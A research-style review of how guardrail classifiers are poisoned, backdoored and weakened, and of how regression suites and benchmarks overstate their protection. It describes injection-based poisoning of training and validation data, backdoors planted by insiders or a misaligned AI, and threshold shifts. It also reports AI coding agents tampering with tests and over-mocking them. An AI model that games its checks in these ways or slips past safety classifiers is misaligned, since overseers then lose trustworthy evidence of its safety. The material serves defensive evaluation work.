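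The results were less consistent for requests already disguised as jailbreaks. The Harry Potter attack made the classifier miss 55% of one kind of jailbreak when a language model rewrote each one around the theme, but only 15% when the researchers just scattered characters' names through the text. This difference suggests the classifier had learned something about the concept beyond a list of words. The short phrase about writing style had no effect on jailbreaks written in code, but the longer one made the classifier miss 41% of them.

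Huang and colleagues also compared the classifier's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and found the direction in which the two differed. In the later layers, adding the concept moved harmful requests towards the harmless side, while adding random text of the same length did not. Lowering the threshold would probably be a poor remedy, because the operator might have to block many harmless prompts to catch the harmful ones again.

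The attack can work without the generator. When the researchers put the altered prompts straight into the training set, the classifier missed 62% to 63% of plain harmful requests and 94% to 100% of jailbreaks. The attack also worked on Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier. An operator that trains directly on submitted text, without writing variants, may still be at risk.

### Poisoned cases in the validation set

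All these attacks change the classifier's scores through its training data. But the experiments also involved poisoned tuning data, in the validation set that Huang and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. They trained until the classifier was right on at least 90% of each kind of jailbreak in that set, and stopped before accuracy began to fall.

That set contained both clean and poisoned submissions. *Rapid Poison* calls it held-out in the main text, but an appendix says the checks used the same submissions that the generator used to write the training cases. The researchers didn't compare the results with those from a clean set, so the experiments don't show how much the poisoned cases affected the stopping point. The evidence is therefore strong for poisoned training data but only suggestive for poisoned tuning data.

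A team that relied on such a set would have little chance of noticing the attack. If 18 of the 300 submissions of one kind are poisoned, the classifier can get all 18 wrong and still score 94%, above the 90% bar. If it gets them right, it scores higher. The score doesn't reveal a backdoor in either case, because nobody has added the attacker's concept to the other test cases. A validation set that contains only jailbreaks also can't be used to measure false alarms, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

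Splitting the submissions at random into training and validation cases doesn't solve this, because one attacker's submissions will probably end up in both sets. Our company should split them by source and date, so that a classifier trained on this month's reports has to pass a test built from older cases or from our own red team's cases. The test should also include harmless prompts in many formats and on many subjects, and we should check the results for each group separately. This would expose most of the false alarms in the table, but it would miss the Omission Attack unless someone happened to test the right concept.

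### From false alarms to a higher threshold

An attacker who causes false alarms through training can also lead the operator to loosen the policy, without directly making the classifier miss anything. Huang and colleagues point out that nobody can deploy a classifier with a very high false positive rate, so the operator may raise the threshold and accept more missed jailbreaks.

If the company recalculates its threshold after every retraining, this can happen without anyone deciding to loosen the policy. Suppose our company has 10,000 benign cases and allows 1% of them to be blocked, and an attack on training has given very high scores to 150 of them, all questions about biology homework. Only 100 benign cases can be blocked, so the script sets the threshold among the scores of those 150 questions, and harmful requests that score lower get through.

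The effect is similar to planting cases in the benign set, but the attacker has moved the threshold without adding anything to the tuning data, which makes the damage harder to repair. A reviewer who reads the highest-scoring cases will find nothing to remove, because the homework questions are real and correctly labeled, and the fault is in their scores.

Rapid Response includes such a recalculation. After retraining, Peng and colleagues set the threshold so that the system refused as many prompts as before. They used the training set for this, and the classifier had just learned to allow the harmless prompts in it, so a narrow attack might not have moved the threshold much. Setting the threshold on fresh traffic is normally better practice, but here the false alarms would probably move it further.

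Huang and colleagues didn't measure how far an operator would raise the threshold, and the closest measurement comes from email. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. As in Rapid Poison, the attacker's messages entered the training data only as spam. They were full of ordinary words, so the filter learned to distrust normal email. With 1% of the training messages, the attacker made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues expected users to respond by switching the filter off. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attack needed, because the attacker's messages were very long. At 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail combined.

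The researchers then tried to repair the filter by changing its two thresholds. SpamBayes marks messages that score between them as "unsure". They trained the filter on half of the available mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter no longer classified any legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the mail. Both halves came from the same poisoned pool, so the results don't separate the effect of poisoned tuning data from that of poisoned training data.

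### Attacks on deployed filters

People have tried to poison real filters through the same channels. In *Attacks against machine learning*, a first-hand account, Bursztein (2018) writes that Google's Gmail team regularly saw advanced spam groups report huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers were trying to shift the boundary that the classifier learned, so these were attacks on training data. Bursztein doesn't say whether any succeeded.

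The spammers could label bad material as good, which the attacker in Rapid Poison could not do. A chatbot with a button for reporting wrongly blocked requests gives attackers the same opportunity. If the operator copies those reports into its benign set, a campaign like the ones against Gmail would also raise the threshold. Nothing in Bursztein's account suggests that this happened at Google.

The second case involves VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to have them scanned by many antivirus programs. Security companies also use the uploads as data. MITRE lists the case as a real incident from 2020 by an unknown attacker. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had taken a sample, used a tool to produce many mutated copies and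 uploaded them within a short time. Several antivirus companies began to classify the copies as that ransomware, although most of the copies wouldn't run.

As in Rapid Poison, the attacker turned one harmful sample into many and added them only to the harmful class, but this attacker made the copies instead of relying on the defender's generator. MITRE describes the result as poisoned training data but gives no measure of damage to any classifier. The copies were easy to connect because their code was 74% to 98% similar and all had the same compile time, the moment a program is built. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues later demonstrated a less conspicuous attack, in which small changes to harmless software made antivirus programs flag it as malicious, corrupting the labels that other classifiers learn from.

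### Checking submissions and what comes out of them

Huang and colleagues tested two defences, one of which used a language model to check each submission for hidden instructions before the generator saw it. The detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean submissions and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones, though it missed 24.1% for one attack on coding requests. A patient attacker could overcome this defence by sending more submissions. If one in ten gets through, about 175 attempts would yield 18 successes. An operator that counts rejected submissions should notice the other 157, unless the attacker spreads them across many accounts.

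Removing the hidden instructions and keeping the rest worked badly. In 35% of the cases the detector caught, the cleaning step deleted the entire submission, and in 56% it left pieces of the injection behind. It is probably safer to discard the text and have someone on the red team write a new example of the same jailbreak.

The other defence replaced the generator with Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. In the attack on professional law, this cut the false positive rate from 98% to 0%, but the researchers tested the defence on only that attack. They also caution that their injections were fixed and written by hand, so an attacker who adapts to the defence could get through much more often. Other researchers have already broken SecAlign and several detectors with adaptive attacks.

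A generator that resists injections better may be weaker. In tests by Peng and colleagues, moving from the weakest generator to the strongest cut the success rate of jailbreaks by about 40%. An operator that chooses a generator for its resistance to injections should therefore also check how well the generator's variants protect the classifier.

Our company could also check the variants. Both of Huang and colleagues' attacks depend on harmless text that the pipeline labels unsafe, so a judge that reads each variant without knowing its origin should flag many of the poisoned ones. They suggest this kind of filter but didn't test it, and they worry that it would remove useful variety. That concern is reasonable because a genuine jailbreak written in code may look like meaningless text to the judge. Having a person review the flagged variants would preserve more of them than deleting them automatically.

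Nelson and colleagues tested a different check. Before accepting each message, they trained small filters with and without it, and rejected it if it made the filter much worse at judging other mail. This caught all of their broad attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against attacks aimed at a particular future email, because the damage didn't show on the mail used for testing. An attack on a single product name would probably escape it for the same reason.

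Bursztein recommends a cap on each user's contributions and a shadow trial that compares each new classifier with the old one. For a guardrail, the comparison should be broken down by subject, format and frequently mentioned names, since the overall difference may be tiny. Bursztein also recommends a golden dataset of attacks and normal content that a new classifier must judge accurately before launch. This is a safeguard only if user reports can't be added to that dataset too.

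## What a passed regression suite proves

A release gate lets a new version ship only if its test results meet conditions the company set beforehand. Changes other than policy edits should trigger it too. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the regression suite automatically whenever the model version or prompt templates change.

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains its guardrail each time a new kind of jailbreak or harmful content gets through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version ships only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and no more than 5 points below the previous version's on any earlier threat. The score on an earlier threat could therefore, in principle, fall 5 points at every release without the guardrail ever failing the test.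 Sangfor's scores didn't drift like that. Its score on jailbreaks written in classical Chinese was 96.65 when the guardrail was first trained on them and 96.24 five releases later.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's gate for its customer-facing agents. A candidate must meet the thresholds on all three test sets: unambiguous cases, attacks and difficult cases, and a sample of live traffic. It then needs a person's approval and goes through a shadow trial and a limited rollout.

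A pass shows only that this version gave the expected outcomes on these cases, as judged by this grader. Any wider conclusion depends on how the company chose the cases.

### The rule of three

Suppose a guardrail fails on a share p of some kind of request. The chance that n randomly drawn requests of that kind all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if all n requests pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This limit is 1% after 300 passes and 0.1% after 3,000.

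This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, who warned against calling an operation safe because nobody had yet been harmed. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, applied the rule to a fraud detector for AI agents that spend money. The detector raised no false alarms on 80 legitimate texts, and they reported a false positive rate of at most 3.8% instead of zero. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

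A regression suite usually doesn't meet the rule's assumptions. Its cases aren't random, since many are inputs that once got past the guardrail, and the company then changed the policy until it blocked them. They often aren't independent either, so 300 variants of ten jailbreaks may give the company little more information than ten cases would. Srivastava and Paul acknowledge that one of their pools, which had 758 texts, contained only 51 different texts. With 758 independent passes, the bound would be 0.4%, but with 51 it is about 6%.

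A random sample of live traffic fits the assumptions better, but it measures the guardrail's failure rate across all requests, most of which may be harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a guardrail that blocks nothing fails on only 0.1% of traffic. It could get through 3,000 random requests without a failure because none of them happened to be harmful. To bound the share of harmful requests that the guardrail misses, the company needs a random sample of harmful requests, which is much harder to get.

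Even a perfect sample provides no evidence about inputs it can't contain. Ordinary users never type the feature that triggers a backdoor, so a classifier with one can pass 3,000 random cases, or three million, and still fail every time an attacker uses that feature. The bound remains correct for ordinary requests, because such failures are a negligible share of them, but it doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the request.

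### Averages that hide a category

Suppose a gate requires a new version to pass 98% of a suite's 2,000 cases. If 40 of those cases cover one category of harm, a version that fails all 40 and passes the rest scores exactly 98% and ships. If the old version passed all 2,000, a list of newly failing cases would make the loss obvious, but a gate based only on the total doesn't use that list.

Real guardrails have gaps as large as this. Pal and colleagues tested a general-purpose language model as a guardrail for four kinds of agent, such as a banking assistant, giving it only a short description of each agent. It classified 85.7% of messages correctly and caught 92.6% of attacks, but it caught only 57.3% of messages outside the agent's job, such as a travel request sent to the banking assistant. Sangfor's original guardrail had a wider gap, scoring between 77 and 94 on six public safety benchmarks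 but 21.56 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a category it hadn't been trained to recognise.

Scoring each category separately, and perhaps setting a minimum score for each, would expose such gaps, but scores for small categories are imprecise. By the rule of three, 40 passes out of 40 are still compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. Srivastava and Paul had about 30 cases per type of fraud, which gave a margin of error of ±19 percentage points, and they advise readers to ignore smaller differences. With 40 cases per category, a company can reliably detect the complete loss of a category, but not a modest decline.

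An attacker can also create this kind of gap on purpose. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The attacker supplies an update to the language model that is designed to make the probe miss one category of harm. Shire and Kim targeted three categories, with five attempts each. In one category, three of the five attempts succeeded without setting off either of two overall checks, one on the false positive rate and one on how well the probe's scores separated harmful from harmless prompts.

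A set of labelled harmful prompts covering all three categories did detect those three attacks. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the results, and no attacker tried to get around it. They warn that such a set protects only the categories it covers, and only while the attacker doesn't know the prompts.

### How a suite loses force

A suite can also become easier to pass while the guardrail stays the same or gets worse. The table lists the main ways this happens. Several of the signs come from *TDFlow* (2025), which catalogues tricks for making software tests pass without fixing the software.

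| What changes | Why a weak version then passes | What the change record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes cases | The failures no longer count | Removed rows and a smaller total |
| Someone skips cases | They stay in the file but don't run | A skip marker, or runner settings that cover fewer files |
| Someone edits expected outcomes or loosens a check | A wrong answer now counts as right | "Block" becomes "allow", or a strict comparison becomes a vague one |
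| Cases stop reaching the guardrail | Something else supplies the answer | A new stand-in component, a test-only setting or a different address; often no edit to the cases |
| Attacks become outdated | Every version blocks them | Nothing at all |

Deletions are the easiest to notice if the company records how many cases there should be. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) stores each suite with a manifest, a file that lists the number of cases and their source. Without one, a report that "all tests passed" looks the same for 1,960 cases as for 2,000. Skipping is similar, except that many test programs print a count of skipped cases, which people tend to overlook when the suite passes.

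AI agents sometimes make such changes. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team reviewed attempts by one of its models to fix software during training. The model tampered with the tests' expected results in 3.69% of attempts and with the surrounding test machinery in 8.25%. The tampering didn't seem to help much. Those attempts passed 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% overall, perhaps because the model tampered when it couldn't solve the task.

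*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports less worrying results from 504 steps of work by four coding agents. The agents never added a skip marker or produced code that passed their own version of the tests but failed the original. They did edit test files in 445 steps, because the task asked for new tests. An alert for every edited test file would have gone off in 88% of the steps, so reviewers need to know what kind of edit was made.

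#### Cases that no longer test the guardrail

Programmers often replace a slow or expensive component with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. Coding agents do this more than people. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of the agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other changes. In a guardrail's regression suite, a mock that always returns "blocked" would make every harmful case pass, whatever the real classifier did. A reviewer would see a test that had become faster and more reliable, but would do better to check the guardrail's own log, which should contain at least one request for every case in the suite.

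A case can also reach the guardrail and still not test it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes email. The test still passed when the benchmark replaced the whole function with a single line that returned zero, because zero was the right answer in the situation it covered. Similarly, if a chatbot case checks only that the final reply is harmless, it passes when the main model refuses the request by itself, whether or not the guardrail detected anything. Gemma refused nearly all of Karne's blunt harmful requests, so a suite of such requests would reveal very little about a guardrail placed in front of Gemma.

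Our company can find these cases by switching the guardrail off in a test environment and rerunning the suite. Any harmful case that still passes isn't testing the guardrail. Srivastava and Paul took a similar precaution when a widely used security scanner detected none of the payment fraud they showed it. They gave it an ordinary jailbreak, which it caught, so they knew the scanner was working and had really missed the fraud.

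Old attacks are harder to judge because they do test the guardrail but don't separate a good version from a bad one. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), Maiorano followed 38 test runs of a marketing chatbot over four weeks. The safety score stayed between 96% and 100%, above the required 95%, and was exactly 97.0% in all 18 runs that used 59 or 86 tests. Removing the safety check from the gate wouldn't have changed any decision. The check may still be useful, since the chatbot's safety may never have declined in those four weeks, but the results give no evidence that it would have detected a decline.

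### A poisoned classifier that would probably have shipped

In April 2026, Bowers and colleagues in Anthropic's Fellows programme published the most direct evidence on whether a backdoored safety classifier can pass testing. Their attacker is an insider, or a misaligned AI, with access to the training data, and so has more power than the outsiders who poison training data by submitting jailbreaks.

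Bowers and colleagues first trained biology classifiers from an open model, Qwen3 8B, on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned examples and repeated each combination three times. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked almost every time at every training-set size. Those 32 examples were 0.4% of the smallest set and 0.1% of the largest. A reviewer who read 1,000 random examples from the largest set would have a 37% chance of seeing none of them.

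*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) had already found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, so collecting more clean data is a weak defence. Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples too few to create a backdoor by themselves could create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model learn which feature went with the odd behaviour. The paper showed this in language models and an image classifier, but not in a safety classifier.

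Bowers and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the dataset for an internal Anthropic classifier that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor let through 67 of 100 harmful test requests, and with 128 it let through all 100. Yet neither poisoned classifier did much worse than the clean one on two fixed sets of jailbreaks, one easier and one harder, so a release gate that relied on those sets would not have stopped either. The researchers concluded that both would probably have been deployed.

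Backdoors sometimes had side effects that tests could detect. In the experiments with the open model, the backdoored classifiers did about as well as clean ones on plain adversarial requests, but missed more when the researchers wrapped the same requests in various kinds of jailbreak wording. A suite with more varied attacks might therefore detect a backdoor's side effects even without the feature that triggers it. These side effects were an unreliable sign, though, and under some conditions they largely disappeared.

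The internal results come from a single training run for each number of poisoned examples, so another run with 32 might give a figure well above or below 67. The researchers also used fixed test sets in place of human red-teamers, who would have adapted their attacks to what they saw and might have noticed a weakness that the sets missed. They didn't put a classifier through Anthropic's release process. The results are strong evidence that a small number of poisoned examples can create a backdoor and that fixed tests can miss it, but weaker evidence that a whole company would miss it.

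### What suites do catch

Most changes that weaken a guardrail are probably accidents, and rerunning the suite is a good way to find them. Updating the main model is a common cause. Shire and Kim set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model whose activity the probe was reading. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a check of its ranking would have missed the problem. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) likewise warns that model updates can silently break classifiers that read a model's internal representations, even as their confidence scores stay high.

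A suite of only harmful cases would miss the jump to 15%, and might show an improvement, because the probe was blocking more of everything. Rerunning the benign set reveals the jump. The company can then recalculate the threshold on the same stored prompts, which brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim reported trying it. This works only if the stored prompts are clean. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt set with harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the probe caught no more than 1.7% of harmful prompts at the recalculated threshold, much as the arithmetic for planted cases predicts.

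Gates also stop bad versions in ordinary use. Sangfor's gate held back two of the six versions that Ming and colleagues describe. They had scored 92.65 and 93.46 on the new threat, and shipped after further training raised their scores to 96.65 and 98.44. In a separate case involving an attack in a less widely used language, the system failed twice and handed the problem to a person. In Maiorano's marketing study, the gate rejected two early builds that gave sources for only half of the answers that needed them. Ordinary software tests would have let both through, but the study did not independently measure how much harm they would have done.

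Crude tampering is just as easy to catch. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano removed key safety rules from the instructions of a system that sorts customer-support tickets, then ran it on 60 test cases from each of two collections. Policy compliance fell by 97 percentage points on one collection and 93 on the other, and the gate reliably rejected the weakened version.

Sixty cases are plenty to catch a failure that large. If they were a random sample and the gate allowed no failures, they would also have about a 95% chance of catching a version that fails 5% of the time, but only about a 45% chance of catching one that fails 1% of the time. An attacker who wants to weaken the policy substantially therefore has to confine the damage to inputs that the suite doesn't cover, or change the suite as well. Changing the suite usually leaves a trace in the change record, but someone has to read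 the record to notice it.

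## Overfitting to a curated test suite without an attacker

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tended to break down when the government relied on them to steer the economy. A guardrail's test score can have the same problem. The score is useful because the test cases stand in for what users and attackers will send. When a company keeps changing its policy to raise the score, some changes improve protection, while others only improve results on those cases.

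Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 13.7% of the harmless prompts in XSTest after Karne retrained it on harmful requests and ordinary chats. Adding 1,350 OR-Bench prompts to the training data, a common remedy for overblocking, cut this to 9.6%, which a company tracking only overblocking would have counted as progress. But Qwen3Guard's recall fell from 42% to 3.5% on harmful requests that the main model would answer.

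Even without an attacker, a test score can overstate protection in three ways. The company may test many versions of its policy and pick one that scored highest partly by luck, repeatedly revise the policy against the same cases, or happen to collect cases the policy handles unusually well. Collecting more cases from the same source reduces the first two problems but not the last.

### The luckiest of many versions

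Suppose our company has 50 versions of a classifier, each of which would judge 90% of requests correctly in the long run. On a test of 500 cases, each version's score varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. If the 50 scores vary independently, the highest will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above the true figure. The winner therefore scores about 93%, although it is no better than the others, and on fresh cases it would average 90%.

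If a release gate requires 92%, each of these versions has about an 8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is about 98%.

The effect grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as the test gets larger. The best of 1,000 equally good versions would score just over 94% on the same 500 cases, while the best of 50 would score about 91% on 5,000 cases. Real versions of a classifier also tend to fail on the same cases, so their scores differ less by chance. With a correlation of 0.7 between their results, the best of 50 would score about 91.7% on the 500 cases.

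Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the problem with a cartoon about jelly beans. If scientists test enough colours for a link with acne, one will pass the usual test of statistical significance.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the same effect on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots. A few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best. In a simulation, this let a model family with a lower average score overtake a better one. Someone buying a guardrail should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tested before publishing its score.

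### Revising a policy against the same cases

Policy teams usually edit a policy after seeing its test results, then test it again on the same cases, so each new version depends on earlier results. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and it can inflate a score much more than choosing among finished versions and picking one that scored highest partly by luck.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this overfitting with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. They split the records evenly into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the variables that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on both.

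The analyst used the holdout only to confirm or reject each variable, but each confirmation involved a little luck, and that luck added up over 500 confirmations. A policy team does much the same if it keeps every small edit that raises the suite's score.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) worked out how fast scores can rise by luck. Suppose someone randomly guesses the labels of 500 cases, 500 times over. The best set of guesses gets about 57% right. If the guesser sees all the scores, discards the worse half and takes a majority vote of the rest, the vote gets about 71% right. With k attempts and n cases, the false gain grows like √(log k / n) when the guesser picks the best attempt, and like √(k / n) when the guesser combines attempts.

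#### Limiting what the cases reveal

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, which lets a team reuse a holdout safely. The team can study one set of cases freely but can query the holdout only through a program. When the team asks for a version's score, the program calculates it on both sets. If the two scores are close, it returns the score from the first set, so the team learns only that the holdout score is close to it. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering once the budget is used up.

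The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the truth until the budget runs out. This requires a large enough holdout of random, independent cases. The number of questions can be enormous as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, but with settings that the proof doesn't cover. The proof's constants are impractical for a guardrail suite, because the holdout would need over five million cases to guarantee, with 95% probability and a budget of one, that 100 answers are accurate to within five percentage points.

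Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, needs only one set of cases. They designed it for public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores. The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best, so entrants learn nothing from small changes in their scores.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not every version's score. With high probability, after k versions are tested on n cases, the reported best differs from the true best by at most an amount on the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). This bound grows slowly with k, so even a huge number of versions adds limited error. The formula still requires tens of thousands of cases to guarantee an error below ten percentage points after 100 versions.

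A more practical variant sets the margin from the cases where the new version and the previous best disagree. If they disagree on 40 of 500 cases, the new version must be right on at least 24 of those 40. The test is lenient, since a new version that is only as good as the previous best would pass roughly one time in seven. Blum and Hardt describe the variant as mainly a heuristic.

They tested this variant on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels, using the majority-vote attack. An ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected by chance. They then applied the variant to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The rankings barely changed, because the entrants had hardly overfitted.

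Blum and Hardt suggest why overfitting is sometimes this mild. People who use a holdout only to check whether their latest version scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. A policy team that tests a few versions a year and ships only clear improvements is probably doing this. An automatic optimiser that tries hundreds of edits overnight and keeps every tiny gain is closer to the majority-vote attack.

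The problem gets worse when several teams use the same suite. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company whose teams or AI agents share their results should therefore count all their tests together.

Neither method helps if the cases are unrepresentative. Both keep a score close to what the policy would achieve on more cases of the same kind, but those cases may be easier than what attackers send.

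### Cases that flatter the policy

Test cases can overstate a classifier's accuracy when they resemble its training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) compared two ways of splitting the same kind of data into training and test sets. With a random split, the detector got 100% of the test cases right, but 70% of those cases began with the same 50 characters as a training case. When the researchers withheld three types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

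Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar gap using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. A classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time on held-back prompts from datasets it had trained on. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could often get the label right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

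Detectors can also use shortcuts to pass tests for AI agents. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a detector that used only seven numbers, such as the position in the conversation and the length of the text. On the standard test, it scored 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), nearly as high as the 0.97 to 1.00 scored by detectors that read a model's internal activity. Its score fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when the researchers removed the differences in position and compared each attack with a copy that lacked only the injected text. The detectors that read internal activity still distinguished attacks from such copies fairly well, so they had learned something about injections, but their scores on the standard test didn't measure how much.

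Because of these shortcuts, which product a company buys can depend on the benchmark it consults. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 prompt injection detectors, each at a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard ranked first on the BIPIA benchmark, where it caught 95.1% of attacks, but it caught 2.1% on AgentDojo, which simulates an agent using tools such as email and banking. A detector from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% on AgentDojo but only 37.7% on BIPIA. Across all 15, a detector's rank on one of these benchmarks barely predicted its rank on the other.

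PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which explains much of its score there. The attacks in Liu's main test were not in that data, so PIGuard had not simply memorised them, but they came from the same source as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of emails, tables and code. When Liu put attacks from the training data into an unfamiliar kind of text, PIGuard caught 52.1% of them, no better than the 55.8% it caught of attacks it had not been trained on.

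The text around a request can change a guardrail's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) describes adding retrieved documents to the input, as many chatbots do before answering. This changed the guardrails' verdicts in 3% to 24% of cases, mostly from right to wrong. A test suite containing only prompts without retrieved documents would not reveal these changes.

#### Requests that the main model already refuses

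A harmful set can also be full of requests that don't need the guardrail. To find out how common this is, Karne put each request to Gemma eight times and counted it as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Karne then measured the recall of four safety classifiers and three detectors that read Gemma's internal activity, separately for answered and refused requests. Each had a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless chats.

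With indirect wording, all seven caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. Llama Guard 3 had the widest gap, catching 26% of refused requests and 4% of answered ones, a ratio of 6.4. The gpt-oss-safeguard model had the narrowest, catching 63% and 55%, a ratio of 1.1.

According to Karne, Gemma and the classifiers both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests. Combining classifiers therefore helped little. With total false positives held at 1%, blocking a request when either of two classifiers flagged it never did better than using the best single classifier.

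The main results also held with Qwen3-32B as the main model. But language models wrote most of the reworded requests, so the exact ratios may differ for requests from real attackers. Our company could calculate its own ratio, because rerunning the suite with the guardrail off also shows which requests the main model answers.

#### A fixed threshold and new attacks

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested what happens when an operator chooses a threshold on one dataset and then keeps it fixed. The three prompt injection detectors tested were one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the 399 harmless prompts in a public dataset, then applied it to other kinds of attack. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed.

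| Kind of attack | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the original dataset | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Scams and misinformation inserted in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Instructions in documents that hijack the task | 69% | 69% | 97% |

All three detectors already missed more than half of the attacks in the original dataset and did much better on jailbreaks, so the results don't show a simple decline from a good score to a bad one. The original dataset may itself be a poor test. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) recommends using it with caution because its attacks are mainly attempts to provoke politically biased speech. Still, the table shows that the same detector at the same threshold can miss 1% of one kind of attack and 69% of another, so a company that tested only jailbreaks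 would think it was well protected.

False alarms changed too. ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of harmless documents at the threshold that had flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

Biswas also tried the attacks hidden in documents against two small language models. About 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other, and the detectors had missed between 53% and 98% of the attacks that worked.

Biswas mainly emphasizes a different finding, that the detectors scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. This follows largely from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detectors missed an attack only if it scored below the threshold, so every miss had a score near 0 and looked confident.

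#### Public prompts and new ones

A more direct way to look for overfitting is to compare scores on public prompts with scores on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

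Young concludes that all the models did substantially worse on new prompts, but about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones. A model that lets nearly everything through therefore scores better on the public set even if it is equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both. The last two columns of the table correct for this by using only harmful prompts. They are calculated from Young's totals, with ranges covering every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

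| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

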